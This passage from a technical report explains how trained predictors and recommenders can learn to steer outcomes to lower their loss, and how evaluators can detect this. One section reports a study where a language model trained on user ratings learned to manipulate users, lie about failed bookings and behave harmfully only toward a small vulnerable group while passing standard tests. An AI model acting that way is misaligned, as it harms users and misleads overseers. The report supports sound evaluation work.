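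The simulation compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. Interests moved fastest under one that always chose the items with the largest δ, which also maximises clicks in the long run. They moved second fastest under one that knew the user's interests exactly and chose the items with the highest interest. Two *bandit algorithms*, which learn from clicks while trying out items they know little about, moved interests more slowly, and random choice was slowest. Better knowledge of users therefore sped up the change in their interests, so a recommender that learns more about its users can also steer them more, even if nobody intends it to. Ashton and Franklin cite this work as showing that recommenders predict better when they make users more predictable. The simulation tracked interests, not prediction loss, but a lower loss follows from the click formula wherever interests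 become extreme.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items at a steady rate or faster, so the recommender can limit how often a user sees any one item.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a system closer to those in use. The system gives each user and each item a list of numbers. The inner product of the two lists is the item's score for that user, and the system uses it to predict the chance of a like. It shows higher-scoring items more often. After each round, it updates the user's numbers only to reduce the prediction loss on the items shown, as ordinary retraining does.

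The paper's main assumption is that users always like an item with a positive score somewhat more than the system predicts, and an item with a negative score somewhat less. Suppose the system predicts that a user has a 62% chance of liking an item. With a middling value for the user's sensitivity, the paper's formula gives a true chance of 79%. If the system is corrected to predict 79%, the true chance becomes 85%, and after another correction it becomes 86%. The loss falls with each round, partly because the prediction gets closer to the true chance and partly because the user becomes easier to predict.

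The movement slows but never stops. The only stable model predicts 50% for every item, and Kalimeris and colleagues prove that from any other starting point the user's numbers keep growing, provided the items vary enough in their features. In the founding paper's coin example, by contrast, retraining settled at 75% because the true probability moved by only a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how strongly people respond to predictions at every level, including high ones, to tell whether retraining will stop short of the extremes.

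In simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues found that the chance of a like moved toward 100% for items with a positive score and toward 0% for the others. They started some runs from real film and song ratings but simulated all the later reactions. The runs therefore show what the assumed response implies, whereas field experiments measure effects on the diversity of people's choices or on their attitudes.

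Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos over a week had probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For 37,000 of them, the recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while another 37,000 served as a control group. The first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

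The experiment tested a remedy and didn't measure preferences or prediction loss, so it cannot show that the recommender had changed anyone's taste. But the rise in interactions is evidence against one version of Russell's claim. If showing these users more of the same had been the best way to get engagement, showing them less of it should have reduced engagement, at least over those three weeks.

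Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a bandit algorithm that treats users' preferences as fixed, although its recommendations shift those preferences toward the recommended items. They approximate the average behaviour of the algorithm and its users with differential equations and study the long-run outcome. The more the algorithm relies on its current estimates instead of trying other items, the more it can polarize users.

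They also find conditions under which the algorithm learns the population's preferences correctly despite its false assumption. Because people's tastes were changing while it learned, its final accuracy doesn't show that it discovered their original tastes.

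## Finding out whether a training procedure will learn to steer

A model learns to steer only if its training favours some parameters over others because of how they affect the data. Many common procedures never do that. For example, a recommender such as the bandit algorithm that Lankireddy and colleagues analysed can change its users' tastes while its training treats those tastes as fixed. It has not learned to steer, even if the change lowers its loss. An evaluator who knows the training procedure can therefore often tell in advance whether a model will learn to steer.

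### Which part of the gradient training follows

The *gradient* of the performative risk lists its slope in each parameter. It is the sum of the model term and the data term from the test at a stable model. Miller and colleagues write it out as

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇log p_θ(z)]

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, p_θ(z) is the probability of z when θ is in use, and E is the average over the data that θ produces. The model term averages the slope of the loss over those data. The data term multiplies the loss on each data point by the rate at which changing θ makes that point more common.

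For the event with an undisturbed probability of 60% and a feedback strength of 0.3, an honest forecast has a squared loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Raising the forecast by one percentage point makes the event 0.3 percentage points more likely, which lowers the average loss by 0.003 × 0.20 = 0.0006. The model term is zero because the forecast is correct, so the incentive to exaggerate comes entirely from the data term.

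Developers can calculate the model term from data they already have. The data term depends on how outcomes would change under a different model, so they can't calculate it from outcomes collected under a single model. Training can respond to the data term in two ways. Developers can estimate how the data change with the model, or they can use results from several deployments to choose which parameters to keep. Both methods favour parameters for their effect on the data, and in that sense the system steers on purpose. If deployment happens to move the data in a way that lowers the loss, the system steers by accident.

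### Training once and retraining

Training once on a fixed dataset cannot teach a model to steer, because the data are the same for every θ, which makes the data term zero. The finished model may still steer by accident after deployment, as when a video gets more views because the model recommended it.

Repeated retraining also follows only the model term. It converges to a stable model if the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, with γ and β as in the convexity theorem. Perdomo and colleagues prove this by comparing two deployed models that are one unit apart:

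- Their data are at most ε apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
- This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ.
- The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance in the parameters, so the best fits to the two datasets are at most εβ/γ apart.

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

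The condition on the shape of the loss matters even when feedback is very weak. Suppose the loss is yθ, a straight line in θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. The best fit is −1 after any positive θ and 1 after any negative one, so retraining jumps back and forth forever. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition on ε for cases where the model influences only part of the data. If at least half of the data never respond, the limit doubles to 2γ/β. Large changes from other causes can still move the stable model from one round to the next, so retraining has to keep adjusting to it.

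Retraining steers outcomes only by accident, and its influence can raise or lower the loss depending on the direction of the feedback. In the founding paper's coin example, where the feedback strength is 0.2, retraining brings the loss to 0.1875, below the 0.21 of a correct forecast that has no influence. If the strength were −0.2, retraining would settle on a forecast of 66.7% and a loss of 0.222.

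If εβ/γ is above 1, retraining may never settle, and even finding a single stable model can be computationally hard. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this problem by allowing a random mixture of models. It uses *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data. An equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond to the models, and it gets closer to stable with more rounds.

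If the outcome is 1 after a forecast of at most 0.5 and 0 after a higher one, retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate forever between 0 and 1. Retraining on all the data so far gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5, which matches the average outcome.

Regret compares models on the data that the deployed models produced, not on the data that the other models would have produced, so it leaves out the data term. The no-regret property rules out lasting exaggeration, because a forecaster that kept predicting 67.5% for an event that happened 62.25% of the time would have a higher loss than a constant forecast of 62.25% on the same data. But the property doesn't rule out a drift toward a self-fulfilling forecast with a low loss.

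### Estimating how the data respond

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that steers on purpose. They develop it for location families, where each parameter shifts the data by an unknown amount. In the first stage, developers deploy many models with random parameters and use regression to estimate those shifts. They also deploy a model with all parameters at zero, to collect data that the model doesn't influence. In the second stage, they use the estimates to predict what data each candidate model would produce and choose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

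The two-stage method needs far fewer samples than one that tries nearby models and compares their losses. Ignoring constant factors, it needs about 1,000 samples instead of a million to bring a model with 10 parameters within 0.01 of the lowest performative risk. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their applications to suit the bank's model, a few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while the other method had not fully converged after a million. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work showing that even a somewhat wrong model of the response can beat methods without one when data are scarce.

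The method steers only if steering can lower the prediction loss. When the model forecasts a single number and the forecast shifts that number's average, the method would find the stable model.

An ordinary deployment history can replace the experiment. The algorithm of Izzo and colleagues first takes plain gradient steps on the current data, then estimates the data term from how the data changed between those steps. Hamaguchi and colleagues note that its guarantees mainly cover a single normally distributed outcome with fixed variance. Their own method works under weaker assumptions, but at every step it deploys the current model and two slightly altered models for each parameter. A model with 10 parameters needs 21 deployments per step, and a model with millions of parameters could not realistically use the method. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and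 Zou, 2021) extends the algorithm of Izzo and colleagues to populations that take time to respond, so slow feedback alone doesn't prevent this kind of steering.

For large models, it's easier to estimate how people respond to a prediction than how they respond to each parameter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that adds the prediction each person received to the inputs of a model of the outcome. Developers can recover the true response if the earlier predictions included suitable randomness or took only a few distinct values, but generally not if they were a smooth, fixed function of the person's features. This kind of model is also useful for detecting steering, and becomes a steering tool only when someone uses it to choose predictions that lower the loss.

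### Choosing among live models

In an A/B test, developers give two versions of a system to separate groups of users and keep the version with the better results. If users respond to their version before it is scored, the test compares performative risks, meaning each version's expected loss on the outcomes that occur when it is deployed. A version can then win by steering, even if ordinary training produced both.

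Suppose the event's undisturbed probability is 60% and the feedback strength is 0.3. One version forecasts 60% and another forecasts 65%. On data collected with the 60% version, the 65% forecast has the higher loss, 0.2425 against 0.24. In a live test, the 65% forecast raises the event's probability to 61.5% and has the lower loss, 0.238 against 0.24. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes about 60,000 people per group, which a large platform can easily provide.

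Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this kind of selection teaches a system to steer. They designed a *unit test*, a very simple problem in which steering can lower the loss. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. That prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's loss, so it lowers the total loss if that variance is above 0.25.

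Models trained by gradient descent alone almost always passed the test by not steering. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judged by their latest loss. With this loop and the same loss function, learners often made the false prediction, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

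A second unit test used a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learners' objective was immediate reward only, so they should not have cooperated. With the outer loop they often did, even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a high reward when selection happens.

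Agents trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated without an outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point chosen to allow cooperation. So optimising for immediate results makes steering less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click. Seeing an article on a topic raised a user's interest in that topic, and users with little interest in what they saw came back less often. They compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 that were selected for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

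Selection raised accuracy faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. At accuracies above 60%, learners under selection had changed their users more than equally accurate learners without selection. Below 60%, they had changed their users less, perhaps because only fairly accurate learners could benefit from steering.

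Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy matters because one that learns faster will also change its users sooner. The comparison suggests that selection favoured recommenders that influenced their users, as well as ones that predicted well. But Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into the simulation, and the results held only if the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment shows that selection on accuracy can increase steering, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

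To reduce steering, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from steering went to a competing learner. This brought steering close to the level seen without selection in both unit tests, though small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not help in the news simulation. An A/B test could similarly assign users to a random version at each visit, so that both versions would share any gain from steering.

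### Bandits and long horizons

A bandit algorithm that chooses between whole models and scores each on the data it produces minimises the performative risk directly, so its objective rewards steering. If it instead chooses between items and assumes that users' tastes are fixed, it steers as a side effect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm of the second kind by Jagadeesan and colleagues. After deploying model A, the algorithm computes the loss of every other model on the data that results. Suppose that A has a loss of 0.20, that model B would have a loss of 0.30 on the same data, and that replacing A with B could change the data enough to move B's loss by at most 0.05. B's performative risk is then at least 0.25, which is higher than A's, so the algorithm can discard B without deploying it.

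The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. Cutting the average excess loss to a tenth can take 1,000 times as many rounds with one parameter, and a trillion times as many with 10. A bandit is therefore much more likely to learn to steer when it adjusts one setting, such as how strongly to promote popular items, than when it searches over a whole neural network.

Reinforcement learning over a long horizon learns to steer whenever present actions affect later results, because its objective includes those results. One example is Carroll and colleagues' recommender that planned ahead. Tsoy and colleagues show how the horizon alone can create an incentive for a forecaster to steer. In one version of their model, the platform scores each forecast before people have responded to it, as a frequently updated traffic app might, so a forecaster who minimises only the current loss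 is honest.

Suppose instead that the forecaster minimises the loss over two rounds, with the second counting for 90% as much as the first. For an event that would stay at 60% without influence, and a feedback strength of 0.3, the best first forecast is 62.9%. This raises the event's probability to 60.9%, which is also the best second forecast. The second forecast is accurate, so an evaluator who checked only that one would miss the exaggeration in the first.

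Tsoy and colleagues then simulated learners that did not know the feedback strength. In one simulation, the event's undisturbed probability was 70%, the feedback strength was 0.15, and the learner observed 100 outcomes after each forecast. Their formulas gave a best forecast of 74.3% and a resulting probability of 70.6%. After some exploration, a reinforcement learning algorithm quickly converged to these values, even though steering lowers the expected loss by less than 1% (0.0013 from 0.21).

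In a second simulation, the learner forecast 0% or 100% at random for four rounds, used the results to estimate the response, and then followed the plan it estimated to be best in the long run. It also reached the predicted bias. These simulations are direct evidence about prediction loss, since squared error was the only objective. But the algorithms assumed the correct linear form of the response and only had to estimate its size, which is easier than discovering how real people react.

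### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a much more flexible learner, with reward as the objective instead of prediction loss. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and trained it as a chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected its best-rated and worst-rated conversations and trained it on them.

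In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. During training, the chatbot stopped mentioning the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is the closest parallel to steering a forecast's outcome, because the model raised its ratings by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic.

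In two other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, or to agree with extreme political views, because the simulated users already liked such replies. This is closer to learning users' preferences than to steering them.

When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users can therefore hide influence on a few.

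The remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues increased the share of safety examples in the training data to as much as 75%, which did little to reduce the harm but made the model look safer on the standard tests. In another setting, the chatbot lied about failed bookings. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

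These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to 10 exchanges was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the influence did not depend on long-term planning. The study had no real users, but it shows that a common training method can teach a model to influence people when the model is scored on their later ratings. Whether a prediction loss rewards the same behaviour depends on how outcomes respond to the predictions.

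### Signs that a pipeline rewards steering

An evaluator can look for these signs:

- **Live scores decide which model survives.** People respond to a version before its score comes in, and developers keep the version with the best score. The risk is greater if they test many versions and copy the winner's parameters.
- **The same people stay with the same version.** The version that influenced them then gets the benefit.
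- **Live and offline results disagree.** A version that does worse on old data wins the live test. Novelty or a change in the mix of users can also cause this, so it is a reason to investigate and not proof.
- **The objective covers several interactions with the same person.** Adding up later clicks, ratings or losses rewards changes in that person's behaviour.
- **The system has learned how outcomes respond to its predictions.** This is a warning sign if the system also uses that knowledge to choose predictions, and not just to correct for their effects.
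- **Developers deploy deliberately altered models.** They may be estimating the data term, especially if the results feed back into training.
- **The model can tell who is easy to influence.** Evaluators should then check results for small groups, using inputs like those in training.
- **The training set-up fails a unit test.** Developers can run the whole pipeline, including the step that picks the winners, on a toy problem where steering pays, and see whether it finds the gain.

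## Splitting a measured fall in loss into accuracy and steering

Even when a training pipeline can reward steering, a particular fall in loss may have come from something else. An evaluator can often find out whether it came from steering by scoring both the old and the new model on data from before and after the switch.

### Four losses instead of two

A platform usually reports the old model's loss before the switch and the new model's loss after it. The evaluator also needs the new model's loss on the old data and the old model's loss on the new data. In the example of the price forecast that attracts speculators, the average price is always 10 and the standard deviation is half the forecast. The old model forecasts 14 and the new one forecasts 8.

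| Squared loss | Data under the old model | Data under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, forecasting 14 | 65 | 32 |
| New model, forecasting 8 | 53 | 20 |

Each figure is the squared gap between the forecast and 10, plus the variance of the price. The squared gap is 16 for the old forecast and 4 for the new one. The variance is 49 under the old model and 16 under the new one.

The reported loss fell 45 points, from 65 to 20. The new forecast would have had a loss of 53 on the old data, so 12 of those points came from learning. The other 33 came from the change in the data, so they count as steering. This split, described at the start of the report, goes back to Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Power* (2022).

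A large steering part doesn't show that the model lowered its loss by forecasting wrongly. Replacing 14 with the correct forecast of 10 would have lowered the loss to 25, with 16 points of the fall from learning and 24 from steering. The steering part appears even then because any lower forecast attracts fewer speculators. Only the last 5 points, from 25 to 20, come from forecasting too low. The table therefore doesn't replace the comparison with a stable model.

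Filling in the table takes some preparation:

- **New model on old data.** The evaluator reruns the new model on stored inputs. If the new model trained on those same cases, its loss will look too low, so some old cases have to stay out of training.
- **Old model on new data.** The platform keeps the old model running after the switch and logs its forecasts without showing them to anyone.
- **Missing outcomes.** A recommender's records contain responses only to items that it showed. If the new model favours other items, the old data cannot show how well it predicts responses to them.

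Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. If the market calmed down in the same month, the table would count the resulting fall in loss as steering. The best safeguard is to keep using the old model for a random group of people, so that both columns cover the same period.

Where that is impossible, the platform can vary its predictions on purpose. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces a classifier's predictions with labels assigned by a simple rule. For example, the test could label all cases with a negative feature value as class 1 and the rest as class 0, then swap the labels after every 1,000 cases. If predictions affect which cases arrive, the mix of cases will change in step with the swaps, a pattern that an outside trend would be unlikely to produce.

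In the simulations, the test detected influence more often when the swaps were further apart, and less often when the real model still made some of the predictions. When there was no influence, it falsely detected some in up to 20% of runs, despite a 1% significance threshold. The test also requires predictions that don't depend on the case, which a hospital or lender could hardly justify.

### When the order matters

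In the price example, one could also change the data first and the model second. With the old model, the loss falls from 65 to 32 when the data change, and switching to the new model then lowers it to 20. The parts are again 33 from the data and 12 from the model, but in other examples the two orders can give different parts.

For the 60% event with a feedback strength of 0.45, the loss-minimising forecast is 100%. Replacing an honest forecast of 60% with 100% raises the event's probability from 60% to 78%.

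| Squared loss | Event at 60% | Event at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, forecasting 60% | 0.24 | 0.204 |
| New model, forecasting 100% | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The loss fell by 0.02, from 0.24 to 0.22. The evaluator can split this change in three ways, and the two parts of each split add up to −0.02:

| Split | Learning, or change in error | Steering, or change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting first | +0.16 | −0.18 |
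| Steering first | +0.016 | −0.036 |
| Error against uncertainty | +0.0484 | −0.0684 |

Fitting first means scoring the new model on the old data. It suits someone who wants to use the model where its forecasts don't affect outcomes, such as an investor who will keep them private. For that person, the new model is much worse than the old one.

Measuring the steering part first means scoring the old model on the new data. This order is useful for judging whether the new model is better for the world as it now stands. In this example the new model is not better, because the old forecast of 60% would have a loss of 0.204 on the 78% event. But going back to the old model would not keep the loss at 0.204, because the event's probability would return to 60% once the new model's influence wore off.

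Splitting the loss into error and uncertainty requires no second model. The error rose from zero to 0.0484 because the forecast of 100% is 22 points too high, and the uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.1716 because the event became easier to predict. This is the split to use for measuring how wrong the current forecasts are.

All three agree here that accuracy got worse and that the event's response to the forecast more than made up for it, but they differ up to tenfold on the amounts. The reason lies in the formula for squared loss. If the forecast is q and the outcome y has mean m, the expected loss is

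q² − 2qm + (average of y²)

Only the middle term depends on both the forecast and the data. The two orders therefore differ by twice the change in the forecast times the change in the mean outcome, here 2 × 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.144. With many cases, the difference is the average of this product over all of them. In the price example the mean did not change, so the product was zero.

Of the fall in loss, 0.144 arises because the outcome moved in the same direction as the forecast. This part requires both learning and steering, so it can't be credited to either alone. Averaging the two orders would divide it equally between them, but only symmetry justifies an equal split. Publishing all four losses is more informative, because readers can then choose the comparison that fits their decision.

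### Estimating the error from a few outcomes

Separating error from uncertainty requires the event's true probability, which the evaluator normally doesn't know. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error from outcomes alone. They call this error the *divergence* between the forecast and the outcomes it brings about. They propose scoring forecasters on divergence instead of loss, so that forecasters gain nothing by making events easier to predict.

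The obvious estimate is the squared gap between the forecast f and the observed frequency p̂. It is too high on average, because a small sample's frequency misses the true probability by chance. With n outcomes, this adds p(1 − p)/n on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of that amount:

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Suppose a forecaster gives campaign A a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, and the campaign succeeds in two of five runs. The observed frequency is 40%, so the squared gap is 0.09. Subtracting the correction for sampling noise, 0.24/4 = 0.06, leaves an estimated error of 0.03, while the true error is 0.04. The average squared loss is 0.33, and subtracting the estimated error gives 0.30 as the estimate of the irreducible uncertainty, whose true value is 0.25.

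A single estimate can be far off and even negative. But the errors cancel out on average, even with only two runs, the smallest number for which the formula works:

| Successes in two runs | Chance | Estimate for a 70% forecast | Estimate for a 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.04 | 0 |

The averages equal the true errors, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should report 50%, even if the company checks only a few outcomes. A small sample only makes the score noisier.

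If the company runs several campaigns, it applies the formula to each and weights each result by how often it ran that campaign. Under this score, the forecaster who understated campaign A gains nothing by steering the company to campaign B.

But the false forecast of 20% for A also adds nothing to the loss, since the company never sees A's results. To penalize it, the company has to run the rejected campaign occasionally. If it does so 10% of the time, the forecaster's expected error is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The company would need to know how often it chooses each campaign only if it divided the loss by that probability.

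The method needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast. A platform that forecasts each person's behaviour observes each person only once, so it has to pool people, such as everyone with a forecast of 70%. The estimated error then leaves out any error from failing to tell those people apart. With the bag of two types of coin, the estimated error is zero both for the forecaster who can tell the types apart and for the one who cannot, although their losses are 0.09 and 0.25. Scoring forecasters only on the estimated error therefore removes the reward for learning more about each case as well as the reward for steering.

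### Pushing people toward their forecasts

A small error is not proof of skill if the forecaster can push outcomes toward the forecasts after issuing them. In the example by Shmueli and Tafti, a platform does this to drivers during a trial for an insurer. They analyse it by extending a standard formula for the squared loss of a trained model. For people with the same features, the expected loss is noise + bias² + variance:

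- The noise is the irreducible uncertainty, the variance of outcomes among these people.
- The bias is their true average outcome minus the average forecast that the training method would give them across many possible training samples.
- The variance is how much the forecast changes from one training sample to another.

If the platform pushes people's behaviour, the expected loss becomes

new noise + (treatment effect + bias)² + variance,

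where the treatment effect is the average change in behaviour that the pushing causes. The loss is lowest when this effect exactly cancels the bias.

Suppose drivers who cover a certain distance average 20 minutes a day on the app while driving, and the forecasts for them average 30 minutes. The bias is −10. If the noise is 25 and the variance 4, the expected loss is 25 + 100 + 4 = 129. Extra notifications that add 10 minutes of use remove the bias and lower the loss to 29. If they also make the drivers' habits more alike, so that the noise falls to 9, the loss is 13. The forecasts are no better than before, and the drivers use the app 50% more while driving. Adding more than 20 minutes would make the squared bias larger than it was at the start.

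How much the platform can gain depends on why its model makes errors. Shmueli and Tafti consider three scenarios:

- **A flexible model with a very large training sample.** Bias and variance are close to zero. Moving the average driver would only add error, so the platform gains only if it makes similar drivers behave more alike.
- **A crude model with a very large training sample.** Suppose that risk rises with distance along a curve and the model fits a straight line. The platform gains by making drivers riskier where the line is too high, and safer where it is too low.
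- **An unstable model with a small training sample.** The variance dominates the loss. Shmueli and Tafti expect pushing to gain little, and the pushes themselves may be erratic.

The third conclusion is probably too optimistic. The formula holds the treatment effect fixed while the forecast varies from sample to sample. A platform that pushes each driver toward the forecast it issued would also offset the errors due to its particular training sample. If it succeeded completely, only the noise would remain in the loss.

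The insurer sees a loss of 13 and cannot calculate from it that the loss would be 129 without the pushing. It would need to know the bias, the effect of the pushing and both noise levels, some of which even the platform would struggle to estimate. The platform will probably not push the drivers whose scores it sells later, so the insurer should expect a loss nearer 129 on them. In the two-by-two table, the forecasts never changed and steering accounts for the whole fall of 116, but the insurer has no data on drivers whom the platform did not push.

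An ordinary A/B test by the insurer would not reveal this. Suppose it sends safety advice to a random half of its drivers and compares their app use with that of the other half. Because assignment is random, the platform will have pushed about the same share of drivers in each half. If the pushing added 10 minutes in each half, the difference between them would be the same as without any pushing. The test correctly measures the effect of the advice, but it does not measure how accurate the forecasts are. For that, the insurer needs to compare drivers whom the platform could push with drivers whom it could not.

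### Groups shielded from the predictions

This comparison requires a *held-out group*, a random set of people whom the predictions do not affect. The model can still make forecasts for them, as long as nobody acts on the forecasts. Their outcomes fill the unsteered column of the table and cover the same period as the other column.

The difference can be easy to detect when feedback is strong. If a forecast of 100% raises an event's probability from 60% to 78%, about a hundred people in each group are enough to detect the gap reliably. The forecast's expected loss is 0.40 on the held-out group and 0.22 on everyone else, so the steering part is 0.18.

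Medicine also needs held-out groups because treating patients according to a risk score can distort the data used to update it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new score trained on all patients would underestimate these women's risk without aspirin, and doctors might stop treating them. The paper proposes calculating no score for a random group of patients, treating them by ordinary practice, and training the next score on their results.

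Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, since doctors chose not to treat them, partly because of the score and partly for reasons that may not be in the records.

A held-out group has a cost, because its members go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose its size n to minimise

(cost per held-out patient) × n + (cost per other patient) × (N − n),

where N is the number of all patients and the cost per other patient falls as n grows, because more data make a better score. Suppose that a patient costs 1 unit without a score and 0.5 + 20/n with one. The best size is then about 630 out of 10,000 patients, or 6%, but only about 6,300 out of a million, or 0.6%. A large system can therefore afford a held-out group more easily than a small one.

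They argue that having no held-out group can be ethically worse than having one, since an inaccurate score then affects everyone. Their proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that a score's benefit depends on its accuracy. They accept that in some settings no patient can go without a score, and that the score will be less accurate there. Held-out groups are easier to defend when the score predicts tooth decay than when it predicts heart attacks.

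### How the shield leaks

Doctors who use a score every day learn how it behaves and may apply that knowledge to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a lasting change in how doctors work becomes part of ordinary practice, which the next score should reflect. This leak matters more to an evaluator who is measuring steering. If half of the influence leaked in the example above, the event would happen to 69% of the held-out group, and the steering part would appear to be 0.09 instead of 0.18. Assigning each doctor only patients with scores or only patients without them reduces the leak.

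On platforms, influence can also spread through training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies tests in which two algorithms learn from one shared pool of data, so each algorithm depends partly on what the other's users do. The paper calls this effect *symbiosis bias*.

Suppose a new algorithm directly adds 2 minutes of viewing per person per day. Training either algorithm on data from the new algorithm's users adds 10 minutes, and training on data from the old algorithm's users adds 4. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would add 8 minutes. But if a test gives each algorithm to half the users and trains both on the pooled data, both groups gain 7 minutes from that data, and the measured difference is only 2. The old algorithm benefits from data that would not exist without the new one.

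Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in a large recommendation system. Their test gave whole countries a new version that promoted recently published items. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose users shared more interests with the treated countries also watched more recent items. Brennan and colleagues do not treat this correlation as rigorous proof, but it suggests that the new version also affected the comparison group to some extent.

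They compare three remedies:

- **Separate the data.** Each algorithm trains only on its own users. In the example, each has half as much data, so the data are worth 5 minutes and 2 minutes, and the test shows 5 minutes instead of 8.
- **Separate the data and the items.** Each group also sees only its own half of the items. This blocks more leaks, but recommendations suffer from the smaller choice.
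- **Assign similar users together.** If 80% of the influence stays within clusters of similar users, the test shows 6.8 minutes. The drawback is a less precise estimate, since there are fewer clusters than people.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three remedies reduced the bias. At the settings reported in most detail, separating both data and items worked best and clustering worked least well. Clustering was the only remedy that did not introduce a new bias in the opposite direction. Without a remedy, the worst tests overstated by nearly ten times how often users took up recommendations.

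*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared pool but estimates how likely each algorithm was to produce each data point. It then gives less weight in training to points that the algorithm being trained would rarely have generated. Brennan and colleagues think these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that complete isolation is often not feasible either. An evaluator can at least check for leaks by seeing whether the held-out people most similar to the exposed ones have changed the most.

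### Models that stay accurate while doing harm

Even a correct split of the loss cannot show whether steering helped or hurt people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives a clear example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and treats only the patients with better forecasts, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

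Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive, and the model forecasts these rates correctly. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of the fast group survive, so withholding it lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%.

Meanwhile the model's squared loss improves from 0.24 to 0.22. Its *AUC*, which medical studies report more often, improves from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes have moved apart. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random survivor a higher forecast than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. If the hospital retrains the model, the forecast for the fast group becomes 20%, the error disappears and the loss falls to 0.20, because the model now accurately predicts deaths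 that its own use has caused.

A similar danger exists with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, who might include people with a recent stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival could worsen, and the hospital would not notice if better machines made the treatment worthwhile for them.

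A rise in AUC is not always a bad sign. If a hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups, its use changes the treatment of only one group. A rise then means that either the group with the better prognosis did even better or the group with the worse prognosis did even worse. The hospital's earlier practice shows which:

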